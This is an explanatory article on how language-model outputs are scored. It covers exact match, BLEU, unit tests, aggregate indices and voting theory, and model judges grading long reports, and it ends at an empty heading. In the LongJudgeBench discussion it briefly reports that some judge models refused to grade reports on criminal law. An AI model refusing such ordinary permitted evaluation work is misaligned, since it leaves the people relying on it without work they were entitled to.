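# Evaluating language models on many tasks, long answers and subjective quality

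## What do standard tests assume about the output they grade?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Researchers evaluate one by giving it a fixed set of inputs, called a benchmark, and scoring each output. For years the inputs were mostly exam questions, short puzzles and small programming problems, and the scoring was nearly mechanical. People now also use these models to draft reports, plan projects, give advice and edit prose. This work mixes several skills and can run to thousands of words, and competent readers can disagree about which version is best. Scoring it is an open research problem, largely because the older methods only work on certain kinds of output.

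### How an output becomes a score

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one answer from a list of options, and its accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally describes grading as deciding whether the model's response R belongs to the set A of correct answers. If A has one member, the grader only has to compare two strings of characters. In ordinary language, A is usually enormous, because people can word the same fact in more ways than anyone could list. Multiple choice avoids this difficulty by listing the options, which reduces A to a single member.

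Multiple choice also changes the task from producing a right answer to telling it apart from wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions with four options each, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and a guessing rate of 10%, it scored 41%. These results make a multiple-choice score weaker evidence that a model could have answered without the options, though they don't show that models rely on clues in the options when they can read the question.

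Exact-match tests don't give the model options to choose from. A program compares the model's answer with a known good answer, called the reference answer, and awards the point only if the two are the same, usually after ignoring details such as punctuation. This is by far the most common method. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring and 40.7% used it for all of the scoring, while 17.1% used a language model as a grader and 13.0% used human ratings.

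Exact match can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Madison". The reply "The capital is Madison" is also correct, but it fails. When *SQuAD* (2016), an early reading-comprehension benchmark, scored one person's answers against other people's, only 77.0% matched exactly. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words. For example, one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

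*SQuAD* therefore also reported F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. If the candidate is "monsoon trough" and the reference is the longer phrase, precision is 2/2 and recall, leaving out the article, is 2/4, so F1 is 0.67 where exact match gives zero. The humans scored 86.8% on F1.

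BLEU and ROUGE extend the idea to whole sentences and paragraphs. BLEU comes from machine translation and builds on precision; ROUGE comes from summarisation and leans towards recall. Both count the words, and the runs of consecutive words, that a candidate shares with a reference text. Neither has any access to meaning. Suppose the reference is "The drug lowered blood pressure in most patients", and two candidates come in:

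| Candidate | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 on single words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug raised blood pressure in most patients" (wrong) | 7 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| "Most people who took the medicine had lower blood pressure" (correct) | 4 | 4/10 | 4/8 | 0.44 | 0 |

The F1 column is the single-word version of ROUGE. A variant that counts "lower" and "lowered" as the same word still gives the correct sentence only 0.56. BLEU calculates precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root. It also penalizes candidates shorter than the reference, but that doesn't apply here. The wrong sentence gets 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, whose product is 1/8, so its score is 0.59. The correct sentence shares no run of three words with the reference, so its score is zero. BLEU normally pools its counts over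 a whole test set, which softens zeros like this one, but pooling doesn't make it sensitive to the difference in meaning between "raised" and "lowered". This was a familiar complaint by 2024. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes both metrics as performing poorly on open-ended output.

### Code and mathematics

Running a program is a better check than measuring how closely it resembles a reference solution. A unit test calls the program with a known input and compares the result with the correct one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the HumanEval benchmark, counted a program as correct if it passed a set of such tests. It also found that programs that behaved differently from the reference solution often had higher BLEU scores, which measure resemblance, than programs that behaved identically.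 Unit tests accept a working solution however it is written, so nobody has to list the huge number of correct answers.

Larger coding benchmarks work the same way. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check whether the new code resolves the issue and breaks nothing else. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the task description had serious faults. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a valid repair fails unless it happens to use that name. The audit covered only hard tasks, so the rate across the benchmark may well be lower, but the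 faulty tasks it found already make up about 16% of the full 500.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

Mathematics with a definite final answer is the other strong case. A checking program extracts the answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs on the output of a capable reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right. On average, though, they rejected about 14% of the right answers, because hand-written rules miss equivalences such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". These misses were more common with stronger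 models.

Some of the misses have nothing to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and ran them through four widely used checkers. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end of an answer could be enough to cause one. Another accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000 because it tolerated a relative error of one part in ten thousand. Xin made these variants on purpose, so the percentages are not error rates on real model answers, but they are a good reason to distrust a comparison between two published accuracy figures when neither paper names its checker.

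Still, people can find and fix these bugs. When a task's result is something a program can run or compute, direct checks are easy to run, repeatable, and independent of anyone's taste. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, describes exact match and ROUGE as increasingly obsolete now that models produce complex work in place of short answers. That seems right for ROUGE on long prose, but it goes too far for exact match on arithmetic.

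### One task, a short output, an agreed answer

These methods share three assumptions. The first is that there is one defined task, so a point means the same thing on every item. The second is that the output is short or can be reduced to something short, such as a letter, a number, a phrase, or a pass or fail. The third is that people who know the subject agree on the right answer, or on a test that every right answer would pass. Benchmark designers have mostly kept to tasks that fit these assumptions. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

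Suppose someone asks a model for a 3,000-word briefing addressed to Ana Reyes, who chairs the finance committee of a coastal town and votes next week on whether to pay for a sea wall. Reyes is an accountant and knows nothing about coastal engineering.

To meet the request, the model has to summarise engineering surveys, add up costs, weigh forecasts of erosion, explain technical terms, leave out what Reyes doesn't need and recommend a vote. One draft may get every sum right but leave the recommendation until page six, while another may be well written but misstate the cost. Sebastian Raschka points out that criteria like these can conflict, since extra caveats make an answer more complete but also longer than the reader wanted. He adds that an average over them can hide a serious failure, and that good style and coverage should not make up for a wrong central claim. To give the briefing a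 single mark, somebody has to decide how much each part counts, which the formula for accuracy doesn't specify.

Exact match fails on long answers because no two writers would produce the same 3,000 words. Measuring word overlap works little better. Deleting one "not" from the recommendation in a 3,000-word reference briefing reverses the advice, yet the altered text still contains 2,999 of the 3,000 words, a recall of 99.97%. A careful grader would have to find the one important error among hundreds of sentences that are fine, and might need to compare page two with page seven to notice that they contradict each other.

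Chandak and colleagues explicitly assume that a grader can determine whether a response is true, which makes the set A well defined. The question about a state capital meets this assumption, since there are endless ways to word "Madison" but no doubt about which wordings count. The sea wall question poses a deeper problem, because two experienced advisers could read the same surveys and recommend opposite votes, each with good reasons. They would include different answers in A, partly because they disagree about how much risk the town should bear.

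Direct checks can still grade parts of the briefing. A program can count the words and confirm that the cost table adds up. Sebastian Raschka also suggests checking whether the passages an answer cites contain the evidence claimed for them. These checks should come before any more expensive evaluation, but a briefing could pass all of them and still be useless to Reyes.

### Grading without an answer key

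For the rest, a grader has to read the briefing and judge it. The grader could be Reyes herself, a panel of engineers, or a model judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of other models. Grading is pointwise when the grader scores one output on its own and pairwise when the grader chooses the better of two. Li and colleagues apply this distinction to model judges. Choosing is often easier than scoring, but it gives less information because the better of two briefings may still be bad.

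Graders can also use a reference answer. Checking whether a response matches the reference is often much easier than judging whether it is right. Chandak and colleagues tried both methods on hard questions from a mathematics benchmark and measured agreement with a rule-based checker, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. However, each of those questions has a single answer to match, unlike the sea wall example.

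A rubric requires less agreement than a reference answer does. It is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that the grader uses to mark an output. For Reyes, it might include "gives the total cost to the town" and "explains each engineering term at first use". Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) warn in *ExecRubrics* that rubrics in ordinary language are often ambiguous and need a model judge to apply them. The grader still has to decide, for example, whether an explanation would satisfy an accountant.

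Any grader's scores need to be reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which repeated gradings of the same output agree. For two graders, researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A score can mislead if there is a weakness in any of the three links that Bean and colleagues use to trace validity: the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that scores the task. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match.

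A grading method can easily be reliable without being valid, or the reverse. The faulty SWE-bench tests will fail a sound repair that lacks `get_annotation` every time they are run, so they are perfectly reliable but not valid. A panel of engineers reading the briefing could have the opposite problem if they judged it on the right criteria but gave it different marks on Monday and Thursday.

Researchers look for both kinds of fault through meta-evaluation, which means testing a grading method itself, usually by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, built such a test for long outputs because existing tests dealt mainly with short ones. They found that current model judges were unstable across scenarios, and that rubrics and references helped but were not always enough. Meta-evaluation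 is harder for a request like the sea-wall briefing, because the experts who supply the correct verdicts may be the same two advisers who recommended opposite votes.

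## What does one score across many tasks mean?

A benchmark with 57 subjects gives each model 57 scores, but most readers want to know which model is better. An aggregate score combines results from many tasks into one number. Even when people trust the grader for every task, someone still has to choose how to combine the results, and that choice can decide which model ranks first. The sea-wall briefing raised the same problem within a single output.

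### Averages and win rates

The plain average of a model's scores s₁ to sₙ on n tasks is (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n. Suppose model A scores 90, 60 and 60 on three tasks and model B scores 70, 65 and 65. A averages 70 and B averages 66.7, so A ranks first, even though B is 5 points ahead on two of the three tasks, because A is 20 points ahead on the other. A point counts the same on every task, so the tasks where scores differ most between models have the most influence on the ranking.

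A normalised average first puts each score s on a common scale with the formula (s − b)/(t − b), where b is a baseline and t is the top of the range. The baseline is often the score that guessing would earn. Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would earn 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would earn 10%. Normalising with these baselines changes the nearly equal scores to 19% and 34%. Some versions instead set b and t to the lowest and highest scores among the models in the table. This gives every task the same spread, but a model's result then depends on which other models are included.

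Mean win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins when it is compared with every other model on every task. With m models and n tasks, this is wins/(n(m − 1)). The size of the gap in each comparison has no effect. B beats A on two tasks out of three, so B has a win rate of 67% and A has 33%, the reverse of their order by average.

This rule became well known through HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which a research centre at Stanford University released in November 2022. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes HELM's original goal as testing all the language models the team had access to on a representative set of scenarios. The metrics included accuracy, robustness, fairness, toxicity and efficiency. Counting wins lets results in different units be combined in one ranking. HELM is now in maintenance mode, and Stanford CRFM's Arabic leaderboard, a later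 one in the series, reports mean scores.

Win rate has a serious weakness. Suppose two more models, C and D, join the table, each scoring about 80, 50 and 50:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70.0 | 33% | 78% |
| B | 70 | 65 | 65 | 66.7 | 67% | 67% |
| C | 81 | 51 | 51 | 61.0 | – | 44% |
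| D | 79 | 49 | 49 | 59.0 | – | 11% |

A now wins seven of its nine comparisons and B wins six, so A moves ahead although neither model has changed. A beats both new models on all three tasks, while B loses to both on the first task and beats both on the other two. If only C had been added, A and B would have tied at four wins out of six. The ranking also reverses under the normalised average that uses the lowest and highest scores. B leads by 0.67 to 0.33 when the table has two models, and A leads by 0.79 to 0.67 when it has four.

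### Tasks as voters

Elections have the same problem, since adding a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) formalize the comparison by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Mean win rate then gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

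The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no rule for merging rankings can meet all of the following conditions:

- It produces a consistent order from any possible set of ballots.
- If every voter puts X above Y, so does the result.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks. Win rate violates the last condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is why C and D could reverse the order of A and B.

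Pairwise majority satisfies that condition. It puts X above Y if X is ahead on more tasks than it is behind, so B stays above A whichever other models are added. However, the pairwise results can form a cycle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found an example in HELM's results for the formal logic questions in MMLU. They compared models by majority across three metrics, which were accuracy, response time and output length. A majority put GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4.

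They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. When they ranked models by average rank instead, adding a model could flip the order of two others in 44 subjects. They were searching for these failures, and the speed and accuracy metrics favor different models. The counts show that failures exist in most subjects, but they don't measure how often an ordinary leaderboard has one.

Arrow's theorem also requires a rule to handle every possible set of rankings, but real rankings may be more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues identify three kinds of order under which majority rule gives a consistent ranking. One is single-peakedness, which means that the models can be arranged in a line so that each voter ranks them lower and lower moving away from its favourite in either direction. This held across all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested.

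The condition also holds for the four models above when they are lined up as B, A, C, D. On the first task, A scores highest, and scores fall on both sides of it. On the other tasks, B scores highest, and scores fall steadily towards D. Majority rule therefore ranks the models B, A, C, D without a cycle, but the theory doesn't determine whether B's two leads of 5 points should outweigh A's lead of 20.

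### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem does not apply to plain averages, because they use the size of the scores as well as their order, but plain averages can still be unstable. Zhang and Hardt measured how much trivial changes could alter the model rankings on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They compared this with the diversity of each benchmark's tasks. Their measure of diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings are as varied as random ones.

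For the win-rate benchmarks, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for models that would change the order most if added. For the other benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but, on average, keeps their order. The final ranking changes just as it would if the task had less weight.

More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six varied tasks, had a diversity of 0.82. The worst change the search found reversed the order of 54% of model pairs and moved one model by 86% of the table's length. SuperGLUE, whose eight language-understanding tasks are more alike, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change found there reversed 12% of pairs and moved one model by 33% of the table's length. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed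 pairs was 0.96 for the averaging benchmarks and 0.61 for the win-rate ones, where missing scores made diversity harder to estimate.

These are worst cases, and the search could randomise nearly all of a task's labels. A milder version, which kept at least half of the labels in every task, still moved one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard by 45% of the table. The trade-off can also be expected because weights cannot change the result if all tasks rank the models identically, and they matter more as the tasks disagree more. This disagreement makes a benchmark that covers many different skills more informative, but it also makes the single ranking depend more on the chosen weights.

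### Which tasks go in, and how much each one counts

In the example, A leads B on a weighted average whenever the first task has more than 20% of the weight. Equal weights give that task 33%, so A leads. Even equal weights reflect the designers' choice of what counts as one task.

If tasks 2 and 3 test nearly the same skill, as their scores suggest, B's original lead on win rate comes from counting that skill twice. Merging the two tasks would leave A and B with one win each. If the designers had instead split the skill into five separate tests, B would also lead on the plain average, by 65.8 to 65. This kind of imbalance can arise unintentionally, because some subjects have more published tests than others and an average over whatever is available gives those subjects more weight.

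Saturated tasks, on which the leading models all score near the maximum, add almost the same amount to every model's plain average and so hardly affect the order. In a win rate, however, a lead of 0.1 points on a saturated task counts as much as a lead of 20 points on another task, even if the small lead comes from faulty questions or sampling error. Tasks that are too hard for every model have the same effect at the other end of the scale. Designers can drop saturated tasks, but the new aggregate is then no longer comparable with the old one.

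### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A fourth approach works even when models have not all been tested on the same tasks. Suppose one model scores 90% on test X and 40% on test Y, and a second model scores 60% on Y but is never tested on X. The first model's scores suggest that Y is harder than X, and the second model's higher score on Y suggests that it is the stronger model. With enough overlaps like this, a statistical model can estimate every language model's ability and every test's difficulty at once. Educational testers use the same idea, called item response theory, to compare students who took different exams.

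Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A fitting program adjusts all three sets of numbers until the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones.

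Epoch AI, the research group behind much of this work, publishes a current version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the expected score rises from 25% for a model with an ECI of 140 to 72% for one with 150. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, it rises only from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI therefore sharply separates models near its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability.

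The scale is arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or if you multiply every C and D by a constant and divide the slopes by it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an ECI of 145 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values.

This method handles saturation better than an average does. The curve is almost flat near 0% and 100%, so scores there have little effect on the estimate. Old benchmarks can therefore stay in to link early models to recent ones. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after normalisation. It also reports a 90% interval around each estimate.

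The formula of Ho and colleagues, which describes each model by a single ability, explained about 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Their capability estimates also predicted a measure from outside the data, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the aggregate measures something real, although some of the agreement is expected because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. It is weaker evidence that the index can correctly order two models released in the same month.

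A single score doesn't capture a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, so some predictions based on it are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

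A score that accounts for estimated difficulty still depends on the designers' choices. Ho and colleagues note that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI also warns that a model's ECI can shift slightly when new results for other models are added, because the program fits all the numbers jointly.

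### How a current index makes these choices

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, from November 2026, which has four categories worth 25% each:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Rating from rubric results and pairwise comparisons |
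| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives met, or zero if the model breaks a guardrail |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Model judge with a rubric; every criterion must pass |
| Coding | FrontierCode | 15% | Tests and a model judge; zero if a blocking check fails |
| | Terminal-Bench | 10% | Test suite, pass or fail |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Test suite, pass or fail |
| | CritPt | 10% | Automatic check of code, formulas and numbers |
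| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and 1 minus the hallucination rate (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Model judge compares the answer with a reference |

Within a task, several of these rules stop good work from making up for a serious failure. No rule does this across tasks, so a model can offset a poor science score with a good coding score. The categories may also overlap, since Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science both require a model to use the command line. If their scores rise and fall together, one skill accounts for up to a quarter of the index.

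The scores in the table come from graders that use different scales. A pass rate of 40% is a share of tasks, whereas AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which reflects how often a model beats others and has no natural zero or maximum. Epoch AI leaves such benchmarks out of the ECI because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, and 1,500 becomes 0.50.

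With a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to an index that runs to 100. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points. The range in the formula therefore acts as a second weight that doesn't appear in the table.

Elo ratings can also move when new models join the comparison, as A's and B's win rates did. To keep its index steady, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses for each model when it adds that model. The frozen rating can therefore differ from the one the company currently publishes.

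The tasks in the index change often. Artificial Analysis lists nine versions in 2026 alone. The June version gave its largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also dropped IFBench, a test of instruction following, because it no longer separated the leading models. The company cut GDPval-AA's weight to 10% in September and removed the test in October. VentureBeat reported that the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 replaced three older tests in January, although the models had not changed.

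Even a change of grader can shift scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its model judges and reported slightly higher scores with largely the same rankings. A chart of progress on this index is therefore meaningful only if all its points come from the same version.

### One number or a profile

The best argument for a single number is that abilities tend to be correlated, as the results of Ho and colleagues show. An aggregate can also track progress for longer than any single test, because each test eventually saturates. And if an independent tester fixes the weights in advance, a developer can't present the best of nine results as typical.

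The argument for a profile is that models with the same total can be good at different things. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall under version 5.0. Its category scores were 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total, but its science score would be twice as high and its knowledge work score much lower.

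The science tests may be harder than the knowledge-work tests, so the profile of Mistral Large 4 doesn't show that it is better at knowledge work than at science. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering address this problem by using the same scale as the general ECI. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 is relatively strong in mathematics, because its mathematics results are those expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

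A compromise is to publish several aggregates, each for a particular use. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. In the finance index, multi-step office work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. This gives the weights a justification that a general index lacks, but frequency is an imperfect guide to importance. A finance department may rarely need to spot fraud, but missing it could cost more than a year of poorly made spreadsheets.

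Whether a reader needs the profile depends on which models they are comparing. A beats C on all three tasks, so the plain average, the win rate, the majority rule and any weighted average with positive weights all rank A above C. A single number is enough for that comparison, provided the gaps are larger than sampling error. Which of A and B scores higher depends mostly on the weights. If Ana Reyes's town had to choose one of them to write its briefings, it would help to know which of the three tasks most resembles writing a briefing.

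## Why is a long answer harder to grade than a short one?

Somebody still has to judge the briefings, whichever model the town chooses. A long answer is harder to grade than a short one because it has more places for mistakes and because some of its qualities belong to the document as a whole. The grader may also read parts of it carelessly, and has to weigh any serious fault against many merits.

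### What length adds

If each sentence independently has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, a five-sentence answer has a 95% chance of containing none, while a 150-sentence briefing has a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰). Most long answers will therefore contain at least one mistake, so the grader has to decide how much each mistake matters, not just whether the answer is right.

A grader who checks each claim in a long answer separately will miss faults that involve several sentences or the whole document. If page two of Ana Reyes's briefing assumes that the sea wall will last 50 years and page seven assumes 30, a cost comparison that uses both figures is unsound, even if each is defensible on its own. The number of sentence pairs that could contradict each other grows from 10 in a five-sentence answer to 11,175 in a 150-sentence one. Omissions are also hard to spot, because a grader will notice that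 the briefing leaves out maintenance costs only if they know it should include them. Organisation has to be judged across the whole document, as with the draft that left its recommendation until page six.

A grader who notices every strength and flaw in a long answer still has to combine them into one score. If a briefing meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria and fails only the one about its central recommendation, it scores 95%. If a wrong recommendation fails the whole briefing, it scores zero. The choice between these scoring rules matters less for a short answer, because the central claim is most of what there is to grade.

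Attention is easier to study by experiment. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. (A token is a word or part of one, and 1,000 tokens is roughly 750 English words.) They inserted false or harmful passages into one copy of each answer and similar but sound passages into the other, at points spread evenly through the text. The grader had to pick the sound copy.

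GPT-4o, acting as a model judge, became less accurate as answers grew longer, and it missed more faults in the middle of an answer than at either end. The other grader was a reward model, which is trained to score outputs so that developers can use the scores to train other models. Length affected it much less, but it detected faults best near the end. The two copies differed only in the inserted passages, so this is good evidence that length by itself can make a judge worse. However, the experiment covered only one model judge, from 2024, and planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

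### LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues tested model judges on more realistic material with LongJudgeBench, a benchmark released in June 2026. It contains 1,944 instances from six datasets, and the outputs average about 9,250 tokens, versus 94 to 446 in seven earlier tests of model judges. People with relevant training supplied the correct verdicts by scoring, ranking or comparing the outputs. For example, three experts scored each report in one dataset, and eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared each pair of medical reviews.

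The team tested eight judges, made up of seven models with one run in two modes. It tested each judge with no extra help, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both. The reference could be a correct answer, an expert's report or other evidence. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight judges.

| Dataset | Instances | Median tokens | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
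| DR-Bench: research reports as plain text | 200 | 9,605 | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| RealDR: research reports with their layout | 640 | 9,610 | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| SurGE: scientific surveys, structure | 41 | 35,949 | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| SurGE: scientific surveys, content | 41 | 35,949 | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| WP-Bench: creative writing | 526 | 2,179 | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| Verify: reasoning that ends in a definite answer | 316 | 1,693 | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
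| MA: medical reviews, insight | 180 | 4,516 | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

For Verify, accuracy is the share of answers that the judge correctly marks as right or wrong. For the other datasets, it is the share of output pairs on which the judge's preference matches the experts'. When judges compared two outputs directly, they were given each pair in both orders to reduce position bias.

The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, averaged 67.4% across the tasks. The mean of all 32 combinations was 56.4%, and guessing the better of two outputs at random would give 50%. Newer and more capable models were not always better judges. In all four settings, GPT-5.2 averaged less than the much smaller Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on lowered Qwen3-32B's average from 57.6% to 52.5%.

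The judge's errors include some ties and failed runs as well as wrong preferences. A tie counts as correct only when the experts also have a tie, and a run that produces no verdict counts as wrong. Some runs failed because the text was longer than the model could accept, and others because the model refused to grade it, as happened with some reports on criminal law.

These rules can hide how well a judge ranks reports. On RealDR, GPT-4o-mini with a rubric had an accuracy of 35%, the fourth lowest of the 32 combinations, but the correlation between its rankings and the experts' was 0.38, the second highest. The judge probably gave many reports the same score, which counts as an error whenever the experts saw a difference between them.

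*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that appears to have used the same 640 reports. One team found that ties were a major source of error for judges that gave a single overall score, and removed the ties by scoring about twenty criteria separately and combining the results. The team also adjusted its readability scores for features of the reports' structure and had the best accuracy on readability, 69%. The best judge in LongJudgeBench reached 57% on RealDR, whose labels cover the same three aspects: structure, presentation and bias.

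The competition's best accuracy on overall quality was higher, at 78%. However, the labels for three of its four components began as a model's scores, which people then checked and revised. This may have made the labels easier for other models to match.

### When references and rubrics help

Supplying references raised average accuracy from 52.6% to 58.7% across all the tasks that had them, but without Verify the gain falls from 6.0 points to 1.9. References helped most on Verify, where average accuracy rose from 55% to 82%. On that task, the judge only has to match a final answer to a known one, however long the reasoning before it. A reference report on a sea wall would be only one of many good reports, so differences from it wouldn't necessarily be faults.

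Rubrics helped judges most on DR-Bench, where they raised accuracy by 16 points. They also helped judges assess the structure of scientific surveys, but made them less accurate on the surveys' content and on medical insight. A rubric can direct a judge to look for analytical depth, but the judge still needs medical knowledge to recognise it. Combining a rubric with a reference was slightly worse on average than using the reference alone. This may be partly because the extra material made some inputs too long. A judge already had to read about 115,000 tokens to rank one set of four scientific surveys.

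### Longer is not always worse

Chen and colleagues also divided each dataset into four equal groups by length and measured the accuracy of four of the stronger judges without rubrics or references. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDR, SurGE and Verify. On DR-Bench it was highest in the second-shortest group. It didn't fall on creative writing, where some judges did better on longer pieces, and medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

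Unlike the test with planted faults, this analysis can't separate length from other factors that vary with it. For example, a longer piece of reasoning may belong to a harder problem. In SurGE, the simplest of the three automated systems wrote surveys of about 2,200 tokens and the other two wrote surveys of more than 42,000, so comparing short surveys with long ones also means comparing different systems.

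A case from the benchmark shows how length can hide a serious fault. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The main difficulty was choosing the field's direction. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and covered the commands for two simulation programs in detail, but included only a few sentences on direction. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

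In another case, the question was about Streamable HTTP, a recently released communication method. The answer mostly discussed a different kind of streaming, yet the same judge gave it 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. Chen and colleagues attribute the first error to superficial coverage and the second to confusing two technical concepts.

The gap is about 3.4 points in both cases, so some of it could be generous marking. If Qwen3-Max added three points to every answer's score, its rankings would not change. The cases still show what a judge can overlook, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much length distorted the scores.

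### How similar the answers are

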